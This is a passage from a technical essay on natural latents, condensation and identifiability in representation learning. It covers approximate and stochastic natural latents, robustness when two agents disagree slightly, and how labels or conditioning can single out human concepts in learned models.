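Any natural latent gives a perfect condensation if we file the latent under all the observables and each observable's own value under that observable alone. If the latent is only approximately natural, the number of extra bits needed to answer any question is at most the latent's mediation error plus its redundancy error. For the repainted dice, where a 6 could come from either of two dice, filing the die's identity this way requires an extra 1/12 of a bit for a question about one roll. A question about both rolls requires only an extra 1/72 of a bit, because the identity is then in doubt only if both rolls are 6.

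The reverse construction gives a weaker kind of natural latent. Suppose three newspapers cover three independent coins and each paper omits a different coin. No single paper reveals all three results, but any two do. The triple of results therefore satisfies weak redundancy, which means that we can recover the latent even if we drop any one observable. It also mediates, because it determines everything in the papers. These papers have no ordinary natural latent, since no result appears in all three.

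In general, we can choose some of a condensation's observables and collect every latent that contributes to at least two of them. If we leave out any one of these observables, each collected latent still contributes to another chosen observable, which determines it. The collection is therefore a weak natural latent over the chosen observables, or an approximate one if the condensation is approximate. The latents that contribute to all the chosen observables form an ordinary natural latent if the others in the collection add almost no information.

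Weak redundancy still guarantees uniqueness, provided the mediator Λ makes all the observables independent. With three observables, suppose we know Λ and X2. A weak redund R is then a function of X1 and also of X3, which are independent, so Λ and X2 determine R. By the same argument, Λ and X1 determine R. Since X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, R must be a function of Λ alone. The triple of coins is therefore unique as a whole. The condensation also separates the three coins, because no coin is above another.

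### When one observation is not enough

Some observables have no perfect condensation. Suppose three papers report, respectively, the first coin, the second coin and whether the two match. No two papers share any information, so each latent in a perfect condensation would have to be private to one paper and independent of the other latents. That would make the three papers independent, which they are not, because any two determine the third. Demski attributes such failures to negative interaction information, which here is I(X1; X2) − I(X1; X2 | X3) = 0 − 1 = −1 bit. Demski also notes that even an approximately perfect condensation is sometimes impossible.

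A more common problem is that noise can prevent a single observable from determining a latent. One flip of a coin from the bag in the first section leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is, but nine flips leave only about 0.005. Eisenstat's definition of almost perfect condensation allows for this by requiring each latent to be recoverable, up to a small error, from any set that includes more than m of the observables to which it contributes. For the coin's identity, m could be 8. The definition also limits the number of latents and requires groups of latents to be nearly independent given the latents they have in common.

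How well two such condensations match depends on whether each is well separated. Roughly, a condensation is well separated if, for any two of its shared latents, at least one contributes to more than m observables that the other doesn't. Eisenstat has outlined results for three cases but has not published full proofs. If both condensations are well separated, their latents should correspond one to one. If only one is, its latents should correspond to groups of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent in one should be approximately determined by a small set of latents in the other.

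Separation is hard to satisfy when structures have similar sizes. Suppose a tree covers 10,000 pixels of a photograph and its crown covers 6,000 of them, but the crown reveals little about the shape of the whole tree. The tree's shape is recoverable only if m is at least 6,000, but the tree and the crown are well separated only if m is less than 4,000.

Eisenstat also describes a random walk, which moves up or down by one at each step. Given the position at any step, the walk before that step is independent of the walk after it. Alice might therefore store the position at step 500 of a 1,000-step walk, then a position within each half, and so on. Bob can do the same starting from step 510. Both models have exactly the required independence, but they store different positions. The position at step 500 has an entropy of about 5.5 bits, and knowing the position at step 510 reduces this to about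 2.7 bits. Knowing more of Bob's positions near step 500 reduces it further. Eisenstat expects that a few latents in one model will approximately determine each latent in the other, but leaves open whether a closer match is possible.

### Comparing the two methods

Yao and colleagues assume that each view is an invertible function of its latents, whereas condensation requires only that the latents determine the observables. If the condensation is perfect, each observable also determines the latents that contribute to it, so invertibility follows.

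Both approaches allow noise that affects a single observable if the noise can be recovered from that observable, because it then counts as another latent. Noise that hides a shared latent violates the assumptions of Yao and colleagues, while condensation can express the resulting error in bits.

Condensation allows less dependence between latents than the method of Yao and colleagues does. Suppose three continuous latents replace the three coins, and each of three views omits a different one. If the latents are correlated, the method can still isolate each one by intersecting views. But assigning each latent to the two views that contain it no longer gives a perfect condensation, because no higher-level latent explains the correlation. The two pictures of a vase with correlated brightness also have identifiable content but no perfect condensation, since a perfect condensation would give them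 a natural latent, and they have none.

Only Yao and colleagues rely on a true process, but condensation still requires agreement about which variables to describe. Demski notes that Eisenstat avoids calling these variables observables, partly because dividing experience into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, although condensation also gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, up to an equivalence.

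Neither method can divide a group of latents that always appear together. For example, we can infer both the temperature and the pressure of a gas at equilibrium from any sizeable chunk of it, so two chunks identify only the pair. If we add a block of metal in the same room, temperature becomes a separate latent, because the metal reveals the temperature but not the pressure. The observations still don't single out pressure, because anyone who knows the temperature can convert pressure into density and back. Alice might use pressure and Bob density until they also observe the dial of a barometer, which depends on pressure alone.

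## What remains when the conditions hold only approximately?

A real barometer has some error, so a latent may be only nearly natural. Alice and Bob will also never assign exactly the same probabilities to its readings. And because they have only finite records from which to learn those probabilities, they may fail to find a latent that the theorems guarantee. A result that holds despite one of these problems can still fail under another.

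### Latents that the observables determine only noisily

The bound on what a mediator leaves uncertain about a redund already allows for small errors. But it measures redundancy errors by H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2), which increase when a latent contains irrelevant detail. Suppose Alice's latent for the box of dice consists of the die's identity and the result of an unrelated coin toss. Neither roll reveals the toss, so each redundancy error is 1 bit.

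Wentworth and Lorell's original definition is more lenient. A latent is a stochastic natural latent if all three of these quantities are small:

I(X1; X2 | Λ), I(Λ; X1 | X2) and I(Λ; X2 | X1).

The last two are small when, given either observable, the other adds little information about the latent. Neither observable has to determine the latent's value, so the die with the coin toss satisfies the conditions exactly. The natural latents discussed so far are called deterministic because each observable determines their value, and they also satisfy the stochastic conditions.

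A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) offered a more familiar example. Suppose the temperature of a bathroom determines whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples, and both change at the same temperature. If you can see the mirror, your skin tells you nothing more about the temperature, but you still don't know the exact temperature. Temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic one is whether the temperature is above the threshold.

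In the exact case, discarding the noise in this way always turns a stochastic natural latent into a deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know whether the same holds approximately, partly because stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data. A researcher can take three measured variables and check whether each mediates between the other two. If so, any one of them is a stochastic natural latent over the other two.

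### A proof, a flaw and another proof

Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025 and published their own that August. In the bathroom example, their argument first replaces the temperature with one drawn at random from those compatible with the mirror's state. It then adjusts this latent until no error can be reduced without increasing another, and finally merges any values that give the same predictions about the mirror. The result is a deterministic latent whose errors are at most nine times as large.

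In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood (2026) describe finding a fatal flaw in the proof after working through it for about 20 hours. The redrawing step was supposed to increase the errors by only a small multiple, but with Lorell's help they found cases in which the increase had no limit.

They still believed the conclusion. When each observable had two values, the best deterministic latent they found never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They also noted that some deterministic latents are always available. A constant has a total error of I(X1; X2), and copies of X2 and X1 have total errors of H(X2 | X1) and H(X1 | X2). But all three can be poor choices. If two long strings of random bits have the same first half and independent second halves, the first half is an exact natural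 latent, while the constant and the copies each have a total error, in bits, of half a string's length.

In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, found with the help of language models over about a month and checked in the proof language Lean. For any two observables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, there is a function Γ of the observables for which

H(Γ | X1) + H(Γ | X2) + I(X1; X2 | Γ) ≤ C [I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(X1; X2 | Λ)].

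The constant C is the same for every distribution, however many values the observables have. Lorell's proof gave C = 1,771, and further Lean proofs reduced this to 698 and then 96. No constant below about 1.948 can work, which is slightly more than the 1.838 that Lorell's numerical tests had suggested. Another Lean proof covers any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are, and applies to both ordinary and weak redundancy.

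The theorem gives Alice a partial translation. If her temperature is a stochastic natural latent with a total error of ε, then Γ has a total error of at most 96ε. Any exact mediator in Bob's model therefore leaves at most 96ε bits of uncertainty about Γ. In the bathroom example, Γ is whether the temperature is past the threshold. Alice can count on finding that in Bob's model, but the exact temperature may be missing.

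### How much a constant of 96 tells us

The two batches of 1,000 coin flips show how large this constant is. The bias mediates exactly, and each batch provides half a bit of information about the bias beyond what the other provides, so the total stochastic error is 1 bit. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. But the batches share only about 3.9 bits of information, so even a latent that never varies has an error of about 3.9 bits. A latent that records which sixteenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the first batch's share of heads has an error of about 1.3 bits.

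Larger batches don't reduce the bias's error, because a second batch of equal size always halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias. The information the batches share grows, but only by half a bit each time they double in size. With the present constant, the theorem is informative only when the observables share more than 96 times as much information as the stochastic latent's total error. A constant near 2 would make it useful for ordinary examples like this one. Lorell also hopes for a proof that constructs Γ, since the current one is hard to follow and gives no practical method.

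However large the constant C, we cannot always find a Γ that leaves no more dependence unexplained than Λ does and has redundancy errors at most C times Λ's. This rules out separate bounds of this kind on the errors, which would have been more convenient.

To see why, let X1 be the coin someone draws from the bag of two coins, and X2 the result of one flip. They share 0.53 bits, and each leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other. Let Λ record the coin in a random 1% of cases and stay blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 99% of 0.53 bits, and its redundancy errors total 1% of 0.47 bits. A constant Γ has a mediation error of the full 0.53 bits, which is slightly too large to match Λ's. Any Γ that isn't constant has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits in total, or 100 times those of Λ. If Λ records the coin in only 0.1% of cases, the ratio is 1,000.

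The stochastic latent does better here because it is randomly either a constant or a copy, which a function of the observables can't be. If we allowed Γ a small fixed amount of extra mediation error, the constant would qualify whenever Λ was blank often enough. The theorem avoids this problem by adding the errors.

### When Alice and Bob disagree slightly

So far, we have assumed that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) still assume this, with good reason, since *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) had already shown that a natural generalisation to agents who nearly agree is false.

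Suppose someone sends a random string of a million bits, X1, through a channel, and X2 is the string that comes out. Under P₀ the channel is perfect, so X2 = X1. Under Q₀ it is broken, so X2 is random and independent of X1. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, and Bob is almost certain that it doesn't:

P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q₀ for Alice,

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰ P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q₀ for Bob.

Alice expects the strings to match and gives each matching pair about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Bob does, so the KL divergence D(P‖Q) is about 50 bits. Bob expects them to differ, and his probabilities for differing pairs are about 2⁵⁰ times hers, so D(Q‖P) is also about 50 bits.

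For Alice, X1 is very nearly a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and X2 determines it unless the channel is broken, which happens with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. This leaves about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or 2⁻³⁰, bits of uncertainty. For Bob, a constant is nearly a natural latent, with a mediation error of about 2⁻³⁰ bits. Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none, although their distributions differ by only 50 bits.

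Fifty bits is a large disagreement in absolute terms, since one transmission would normally settle it at odds of about 2⁵⁰ to 1. The counterexample rules out a bound proportional to the divergence, because we can make the strings as long as we like.

Much smaller disagreements can also cause trouble. Suppose Bob instead gives the broken channel a probability of 1%, while Alice's remains 2⁻⁵⁰. The divergence is then below half a bit in either direction. Bob could use a latent that records the string if the two strings match and "no match" otherwise. This latent mediates almost perfectly, and each of its redundancy errors is only 0.08 bits. Yet by Bob's probabilities, it leaves about 10,000 bits of uncertainty about X1, because 1% of the time it contains almost no information about a million-bit string. In the other 99% of cases it gives Alice's latent exactly, so the average uncertainty in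 bits makes the translation look worse than it usually is.

The same latent also helps in the original example. If Alice and Bob both record the matching string or "no match", their redundancy errors are below 2⁻⁴⁰ bits and their mediation errors are even smaller. They then apply the same rule to the same observations and disagree only about how often each answer will occur.

### Proposed repairs for natural latents

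One of the three repairs that *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests is to measure closeness by something other than KL divergence, since P and Q are intuitively very different. Wentworth is reluctant to do this because KL divergence fits the information-theoretic and thermodynamic methods he hopes to use later. A second repair is to assume a single true distribution and have both agents look for latents that are approximately natural over it.

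The third is to require a latent to survive updates, which the essay explores through resampling. For each observable, an agent draws a new value from its distribution given the other observables, and the list of new values is the latent. Alice's list will nearly always contain the transmitted string and Bob's will nearly always be noise, so the amounts of information still differ by about a million bits. But Alice and Bob agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what each value of the latent implies about the observables. A July 2024 addition to the essay gives a bound of this kind for any two distributions. The bound loosens as the number of observables grows, though this matters less for someone who considers only a few at a time.

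Some readers questioned whether robustness was desirable. One pointed out that a single decisive experiment can be summarised in very few bits and still change how neuroscientists divide up the brain's activity. Another suggested that a sensible agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate set of latents for each. Recording "no match" is similar, because it tracks which hypothesis the data support.

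These replies make the counterexample less worrying for Alice and Bob's concepts, but they don't restore the theorem. Two agents trained on similar data may be close in a stronger sense than KL divergence, but the essay doesn't identify one that would make the theorem hold.

### Similar predictions from dissimilar networks

A similar difficulty arises in research on identifiability. Some models, including language models and image classifiers, turn an input x into a vector f(x), assign a vector g(y) to each possible label or next token y, and give y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If two such models give exactly the same probabilities and meet the conditions described earlier, their vectors f(x) differ only by an invertible linear map.

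In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models' distributions does not guarantee that their representations are similar. Their construction starts with a model whose label vectors have the same length but different directions. Each input's vector lies closest to the vector of its correct label. A second model swaps the labels' directions and moves each input's vector along with its label's, so that the angle between them stays the same.

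As the label vectors in both models get longer, each model gives the correct label a probability closer to 1, so their predictions converge. But the input vectors don't change, and no linear map takes one model's arrangement of them to the other's. In a simulation, increasing the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linearly related, stayed at about 0.001.

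The difference barely affects KL divergence, which weights each label by its probability. If a model assigns nearly all the probability to "cat" for a picture, the divergence changes little whether "lorry" or "ship" ranks second. But the arrangement of the vectors depends on those small probabilities.

The models may still contain the same information. In two dimensions, the construction can rotate each cluster of inputs to a new place, so anyone who knows both arrangements can compute one from the other. By the standard used for natural latents, these representations are equivalent up to relabelling. The result matters more to researchers who look for concepts with linear probes, which predict a concept from a weighted sum of a network's internal values, because a probe that works on one model may have no counterpart in the other.

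Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement when they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They limited the vectors to two dimensions to plot them. In one run, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, while in another they lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions differed considerably despite the similar losses.

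### Distances that do control the representation

The 2025 paper also gives a positive result, which limits how dissimilar two models' representations can be. It uses a distance based on how much the differences between the models' log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most ε and the vectors have M dimensions, a measure of the representations' dissimilarity is at most 2Mε. The measure lies between 0 and 1 in practice, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). With 1,000 dimensions, ε must be below 0.0005. The CIFAR-10 models had a distance of about 1.55, far above the limit of 0.25 for two dimensions.

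In simpler simulations, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 copies of each network, with layers from 16 to 256 units wide, on a task with two-dimensional inputs, and kept those that were over 90% accurate. As the networks got wider, the average distance between copies and the spread of those distances both fell, and the copies' representations became more alike. This suggests that training favours similar solutions for reasons that the bound doesn't account for.

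A follow-up in 2026 uses a simpler distance. A model's logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) before it converts them into probabilities, and the logit distance is the root mean square difference between two models' scores. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small logit distance implies nearly linearly related representations. KL divergence can control this distance too if at least one of the models gives every label a probability of at least some τ > 0. The bound is stronger if both models do:

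(logit distance)² ≤ [4 (log τ)² / τ] × KL divergence.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in brackets is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 would allow a squared logit distance of over 23,000. The dependence on τ is also close to the best possible, so a better proof wouldn't tighten the bound much.

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, usually by minimising KL divergence. The practical remedy is to train the student to match the teacher's logits instead. Nielsen and colleagues found that this made the students' representations closer to linear transformations of the teacher's. On one set of images, linear probes also recovered the teacher's concepts much better from these students than from students trained with KL divergence.

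Both lines of work have led to similar advice, to use a stronger measure of agreement. But the proof for logit distance covers only the last layer of a particular family of models with the same number of dimensions. There is no equivalent yet for natural latents, which are supposed to apply to Bob whatever his model looks like.

### Slightly wrong assumptions about the process

Identifiability theorems can also fail when the true process lies just outside the assumed class. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) explains why this is a serious problem for flexible classes. Kivva and colleagues proved that clustered or normally distributed latents are identifiable up to an affine map when the mixing is piecewise affine. But piecewise affine functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including one that contains a radius-dependent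 rotation. So the theorem separates the true mixing function from false ones that produce nearly identical data.

Buchholz and Schölkopf tested this with two normally distributed latents and a piecewise linear approximation to the rotation. They started an autoencoder at the correct solution and continued training, which moved it to a plain rotation or reflection of the observations. The training procedure's bias toward simple functions outweighed any evidence in the data about the true mixing.

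Results are more robust for a narrower class of mixing functions, those close to a local isometry. A local isometry preserves small distances, like bending a sheet of paper without stretching it. Suppose the latents are independent and non-normal, and let Θ measure how far the mixing function is from a local isometry. Among the models that fit the data, a learner can choose the one whose mixing function is closest to a local isometry. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that the average correlation between this model's latents and the true ones is at least 1 − CΘ², where C doesn't depend on the mixing function, so recovery smoothly approaches exact as Θ shrinks to 0.

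The learner must choose the near-isometry, because other models with very different latents usually fit the data equally well. Any theorem in the field may therefore offer little help with real data if its assumed class can approximate these false solutions, even if the exact result is convincing.

### A test with five known causes

Most methods have been tested only on data that their authors simulated. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tried three of them on a physical experiment. The apparatus is a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two polarising filters in between. The filters dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between them. The five latents are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angle of each filter. The experimenters set all five, so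 they know the true values.

They chose the values from distributions that satisfied each method's assumptions, so only the mixing function was outside their control. They also trained a small network to imitate the camera and used it with a model of the sensors to produce noiseless versions of the same data.

The method of Buchholz and colleagues requires one intervention on each latent. Gamella and colleagues gave it 10,000 pictures from each of six environments. The method of Yao and colleagues uses several views, here the pictures, a set of light and current readings, and one sensor for each filter's angle. CITRIS uses sequences in which the learner knows which latent someone intervened on at each step.

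| Method | Measure | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues | Average correlation with the true latents (1 is best) | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Errors in the recovered graph (0 is best) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | R² between each latent and its match (1 is best) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² between a latent and a wrong match (0 is best) | 0.62 | 0.64 |

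The interventional method worked fairly well on the simulated data but failed on the real data, where each of its five runs gave a different graph. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise. The method assumes a mixing function without noise, but the lamp flickers, the sensors are imperfect, and the filters change how much both matter.

The multi-view method recovered the three colours from the pictures and light readings, even though those readings don't always determine the colours. It failed to recover the angles, which should have been easier because each angle sensor gives an almost perfect reading. The encoders for those sensors learned what they should have, but the picture encoder did not pick up the angles. The pictures do contain that information, since a network with the same architecture found the angles when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. Results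 were much the same on the simulated data, so noise can't be the main explanation.

CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, and Gamella and colleagues couldn't determine why. They had left out a step in the original experiments that uses the true latents to select the best model, because the true latents are unknown in practice. They tried a wide range of settings, reproduced earlier simulations and consulted the developers of the other two methods, but they couldn't rule out problems with network architecture or the amount of data.

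The angle sensors are the most informative case for Alice and Bob. Two views shared a latent, and both contained enough information to determine it almost exactly, but training still failed to recover it. A uniqueness theorem rules out other solutions, but it doesn't make the correct one easy to find. Gamella and colleagues argue that the field now needs reliable implementations at least as much as weaker assumptions.

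Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (*Block Disentanglement in CRL*, 2026) try to make progress on both. They let each intervention affect an unknown group of latents and aim to recover only the block of all latents that at least one intervention affects. This is possible if no latent outside the block influences one inside it, and if the changes in the log density across environments point in enough different directions to span the block. They also apply the method to videos of a simulated robot, where the theorem doesn't apply because successive frames are dependent and the number of latents is uncertain. The learned representation still keeps much of the information about the block. But the simulated videos don't include the sensor noise that caused trouble in the tunnel.

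### Linear analysis of learned representations

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) starts from networks that people already use and distinguishes two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if separate training runs give the same result up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if that result also matches the true latents. Each definition allows an error of up to ε.

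The main theorem covers a network's internal layers as well as its last one. Suppose two trained networks give the same outputs, and the later layers of each stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The internal representations then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). If L is 0.01, the square root is about 0.14, so even slight distortion matters. Linear independent component analysis can remove most of the remaining rotation.

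This held only partly in trained networks. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, matching the coordinates left an average error of 0.219, as a fraction of the representation's width. The best rotation reduced the error to 0.150, but finding it required comparing the two models directly. Independent component analysis, which is applied to each model separately, reduced the error from 0.219 to 0.202, a quarter of the best rotation's improvement. For masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of images, it achieved almost 60% of that improvement.

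Recovering the true latents takes stronger assumptions. The latents must be independent and non-Gaussian, the true mixing function must also nearly preserve small distances, and the network must reconstruct its inputs perfectly. On four collections of images with known factors, applying linear analysis to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average score for keeping factors separate from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. The researchers used the known factors to choose among trained models, as was also done for the comparison methods.

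Nelson and colleagues also applied the analysis to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope pictures of cells. Biologists want to know whether switching off a gene has changed a cell, but pictures also vary for technical reasons, such as differences between plates of cells. They trained classifiers to distinguish altered cells from unaltered ones and tested them on plates not used in training. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

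| Representation | Average score over six genes |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.690 |
| Rescaled so that the coordinates are uncorrelated | 0.717 |
| Rescaled, then rotated at random | 0.703 |
| Rescaled, then rotated by independent component analysis | 0.733 |

All three rescaled versions contain the same information, so the differences between them come from the choice of axes. The classifier's decision trees examine one coordinate at a time, so they benefit when a single coordinate captures something relevant. Independent component analysis improved the score for every gene. It also concentrated the useful information in fewer coordinates, as we would expect if it had partly separated biological from technical variation.

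However, rescaling alone produced about two thirds of the improvement, and nobody knows the true latents behind these pictures. Nelson and colleagues also say they can't easily test whether the networks or the cells satisfy the limit on distortion. The experiment is good evidence that the new axes are more useful on unfamiliar plates, but much weaker evidence that each axis corresponds to a real biological cause.

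## Which human concepts meet these conditions?

Whether Alice can count on finding a concept in Bob's model depends on the concept and on which two parts of the world she considers. The table gives the result for four concepts, assuming that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both parts and that Bob's latents explain all the dependence between the two parts.

| Concept | Parts of the world | Does each part determine it? | Does it explain all the dependence? | Must Bob's latents determine it? |
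|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a gas | Two separated regions | Almost | Almost | Yes, to within a small error |
| Colour of a bicycle | Two patches of a photograph | Yes, in ordinary light | No | Yes |
| Species of an animal | Two tissue samples | Yes | No | Yes |
| An unspoken intention | Two actions | No | Possibly | No |

Temperature comes closest to satisfying both conditions, but the result depends on how precisely Alice states it. The velocities of all the molecules in a cubic millimetre of room air would reveal its temperature to within about 1.5 millionths of a degree. If Alice rounds to the nearest degree, two such regions almost always give the same answer, so redundancy holds. But the regions share about 17 bits of information about the digits after the decimal point, so the rounded temperature is a poor mediator. If she rounds to the nearest hundred-thousandth of a degree,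 every error is below 1 bit. Only the redundancy of Alice's concept matters for finding it in Bob's model, so his latents determine the temperature to the nearest degree almost perfectly.

Wentworth and Lorell use a bicycle's colour as their example of a redund, because any small patch of a photograph that shows the frame reveals the colour. The colour doesn't mediate between patches, because they also share the lighting and the bicycle's shape. If one patch is in deep shadow, for example, its neighbour probably is too. The theorem that a mediator determines every redund still applies, so Bob's latents determine the colour, though he may have no separate variable for it. Under a lamp of unknown tint, the colour may not be redundant, because one patch may not be enough to distinguish a white frame from an orange one.

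The choice of parts can matter as much as the concept. A comment on *Natural latents the concepts*, an essay about the theory, points out that you can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, because it could just as well be part of a cat or an elephant. Species is therefore a redund over tissue samples that contain the animal's DNA, but not over atoms. Even over tissue samples, species doesn't mediate, because two samples from one animal also share the rest of its genome.

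An employee who secretly intends to resign might update her CV and turn down a two-year project. Her intention may explain why these actions tend to occur together, but each is also common among people who plan to stay. The intention is then a mediator but not a redund, like the disease in the medical test example, and Bob may explain the same actions without it.

In the other direction, Alice's mediator is still guaranteed to determine anything in Bob's model that each part reveals by itself. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* illustrates this with a biased die. If some values in Bob's network encode only how often a 1 or a 2 comes up, and each batch of rolls alone reveals that frequency, then Alice's variable for the bias determines those values. In the employee example, there may be nothing informative that each action reveals by itself, in which case the guarantee would cover nothing useful.

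### A concept seen by noisy sensors

Many concepts fall between these cases, because each part of the world gives good but imperfect evidence about them. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be on or off, and sensors report its state with independent errors 5% of the time. If X1 and X2 are the readings of one sensor each, the machine's state mediates between them exactly. The uncertainty that remains after one reading is

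−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.29 bits.

By the bound on mediators, any exact mediator in Bob's model leaves at most 2 × 0.286, or about 0.57, bits of uncertainty about the state. This is a weak guarantee because the state has only 1 bit of entropy.

A better proof couldn't improve this bound much. The sensors disagree 9.5% of the time, and Bob could have a latent that has the same statistical relationship to them as the machine's state but takes the opposite value whenever they disagree. When the sensors agree, the state and Bob's latent each occasionally differ from the sensors' reading, and they may do so at different times, which adds another 0.5%. The two then differ in 10% of cases, so Bob's latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the state. Factor analysis has the same kind of indeterminacy.

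With five sensors in each part, a majority vote is wrong 0.12% of the time and leaves 0.013 bits of uncertainty, so the bound falls to about 0.03 bits. Using all the readings, which distinguishes a unanimous vote from a narrow one, lowers the bound to 0.014 bits. These figures assume that the sensors' errors are independent. If a shared cable fault reverses all five readings in a part 5% of the time, five sensors are no better than one. If the same fault can affect both parts, the machine's state no longer mediates between them.

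The employee's intention could become nearly redundant in the same way if it influenced many small actions in each of two separate months. If she deliberately behaved as she would have without that intention, no number of observations would help.

### Concepts built from several latents

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that everyday concepts like cars, trees and rolling probably each involve several latents that satisfy different conditions, rather than a single natural latent. In *Towards a less bullshit model of semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell sketch how this might work for a teacup, using a simulation that tracks each of its particles over time. The cup's shape is roughly a natural latent over moments, because it stays the same and any moment reveals it. Its path is roughly a natural latent over particles, because any one particle's motion reveals how the cup moves, at least to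 someone who already knows the shape. The word "teacup" could then refer to a cluster of similar shapes, and "free fall" to a cluster of similar paths.

The essay tests the clustering step on a standard data set of about 150 irises, with four measurements of each flower. It runs the same algorithm from two starting points, one for Alice and one for Bob. Each set of cluster labels had an entropy of about 1.57 bits, and knowing one set left only about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other. This was an easy test, because Alice and Bob had the same flowers and the same four measurements. The essay acknowledges that cluster labels are far too simple for the meanings of most words, and leaves open which features of a shape an agent should use to form clusters.

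### How labels single out a concept

In the earlier gas example, two chunks identified temperature and pressure only as a pair, so Bob could use density in place of pressure. Human labels can act as an auxiliary variable that settles which variable Alice means.

Suppose people squeeze tyres and label some of them firm, and the chance of that label depends only on the pressure. If x stands for measurements of the gas that determine its pressure, Bayes' rule gives

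p(x | firm) / p(x) = P(firm | x) / P(firm).

A learner can estimate the left side by comparing the labelled tyres with all tyres, much like comparing time segments in the theorems on auxiliary variables. The right side depends only on the pressure. If higher pressure always makes the label more likely, the ratio is an invertible function of pressure. Bob can keep temperature and density as his variables, because the labels show which function of them Alice cares about.

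Labels identify whatever people respond to, which may differ from what people mean by the label. If people also tend to call thick-walled tyres firm, and x includes wall thickness, the ratio mixes thickness with pressure. More labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of that mixture more precise.

### Concepts as directions

In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) extend this idea to several concepts at once. They model observations as X = f(Z), where f is one-to-one and differentiable, without assuming that Z is the true cause of the data. A concept is a direction in the space of the latents Z, and its value is a weighted sum of those latents. Redness and size, for example, might be two different weighted sums.

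Instead of intervening by repainting objects, a researcher can select pictures in which the object looks about as red as some value b. If t is the true redness and people judge it with normally distributed noise of variance σ², the chance of selecting a picture is proportional to exp(−(t − b)²/2σ²). Rajendran and colleagues call this conditioning on a concept. It is usually easier than intervening, and it works for things like psychological traits that researchers can't set. However, it doesn't show what causes what. For example, selecting red objects yields more tomatoes, even though painting an object red doesn't make it a tomato.

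Suppose the only concept is redness, t, with σ = 1, and the researcher collects one set of pictures with b = 3 and another with b = 5. The log ratio of the first set's density to that of ordinary pictures is −(t − 3)²/2 plus a constant, which is the same for a redness of 2 as for a redness of 4. Subtracting it from the log ratio for the second set leaves 2t plus a constant, which determines the redness up to scale and shift.

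For n concepts with linearly independent directions, the theorem requires at least n + 2 data sets, one of ordinary data and the rest conditioned on concepts. The conditioned sets must use sufficiently varied combinations and values of the concepts. For any two concepts, some set must condition on the first but not the second. If every red object in the data is large and every large object is red, the two concepts can't be distinguished. When the requirements are met, the data determine the value of each concept up to order, scale and shift. Five concepts require seven data sets even if Z has 1,000 dimensions, whereas recovering all of Z through interventions would typically take about 1,000.

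Unlike the earlier theorems on auxiliary variables, this one doesn't require the latents to be independent. I think the linearity assumption also restricts little by itself, because f is unrestricted and we can usually choose latents that make a given concept one of the coordinates. The stronger assumption is that people's selections depend only on the stated concepts, with normal noise of constant variance. In simulations that met these assumptions, with two to four concepts among three to eight latents, the recovered values explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true values.

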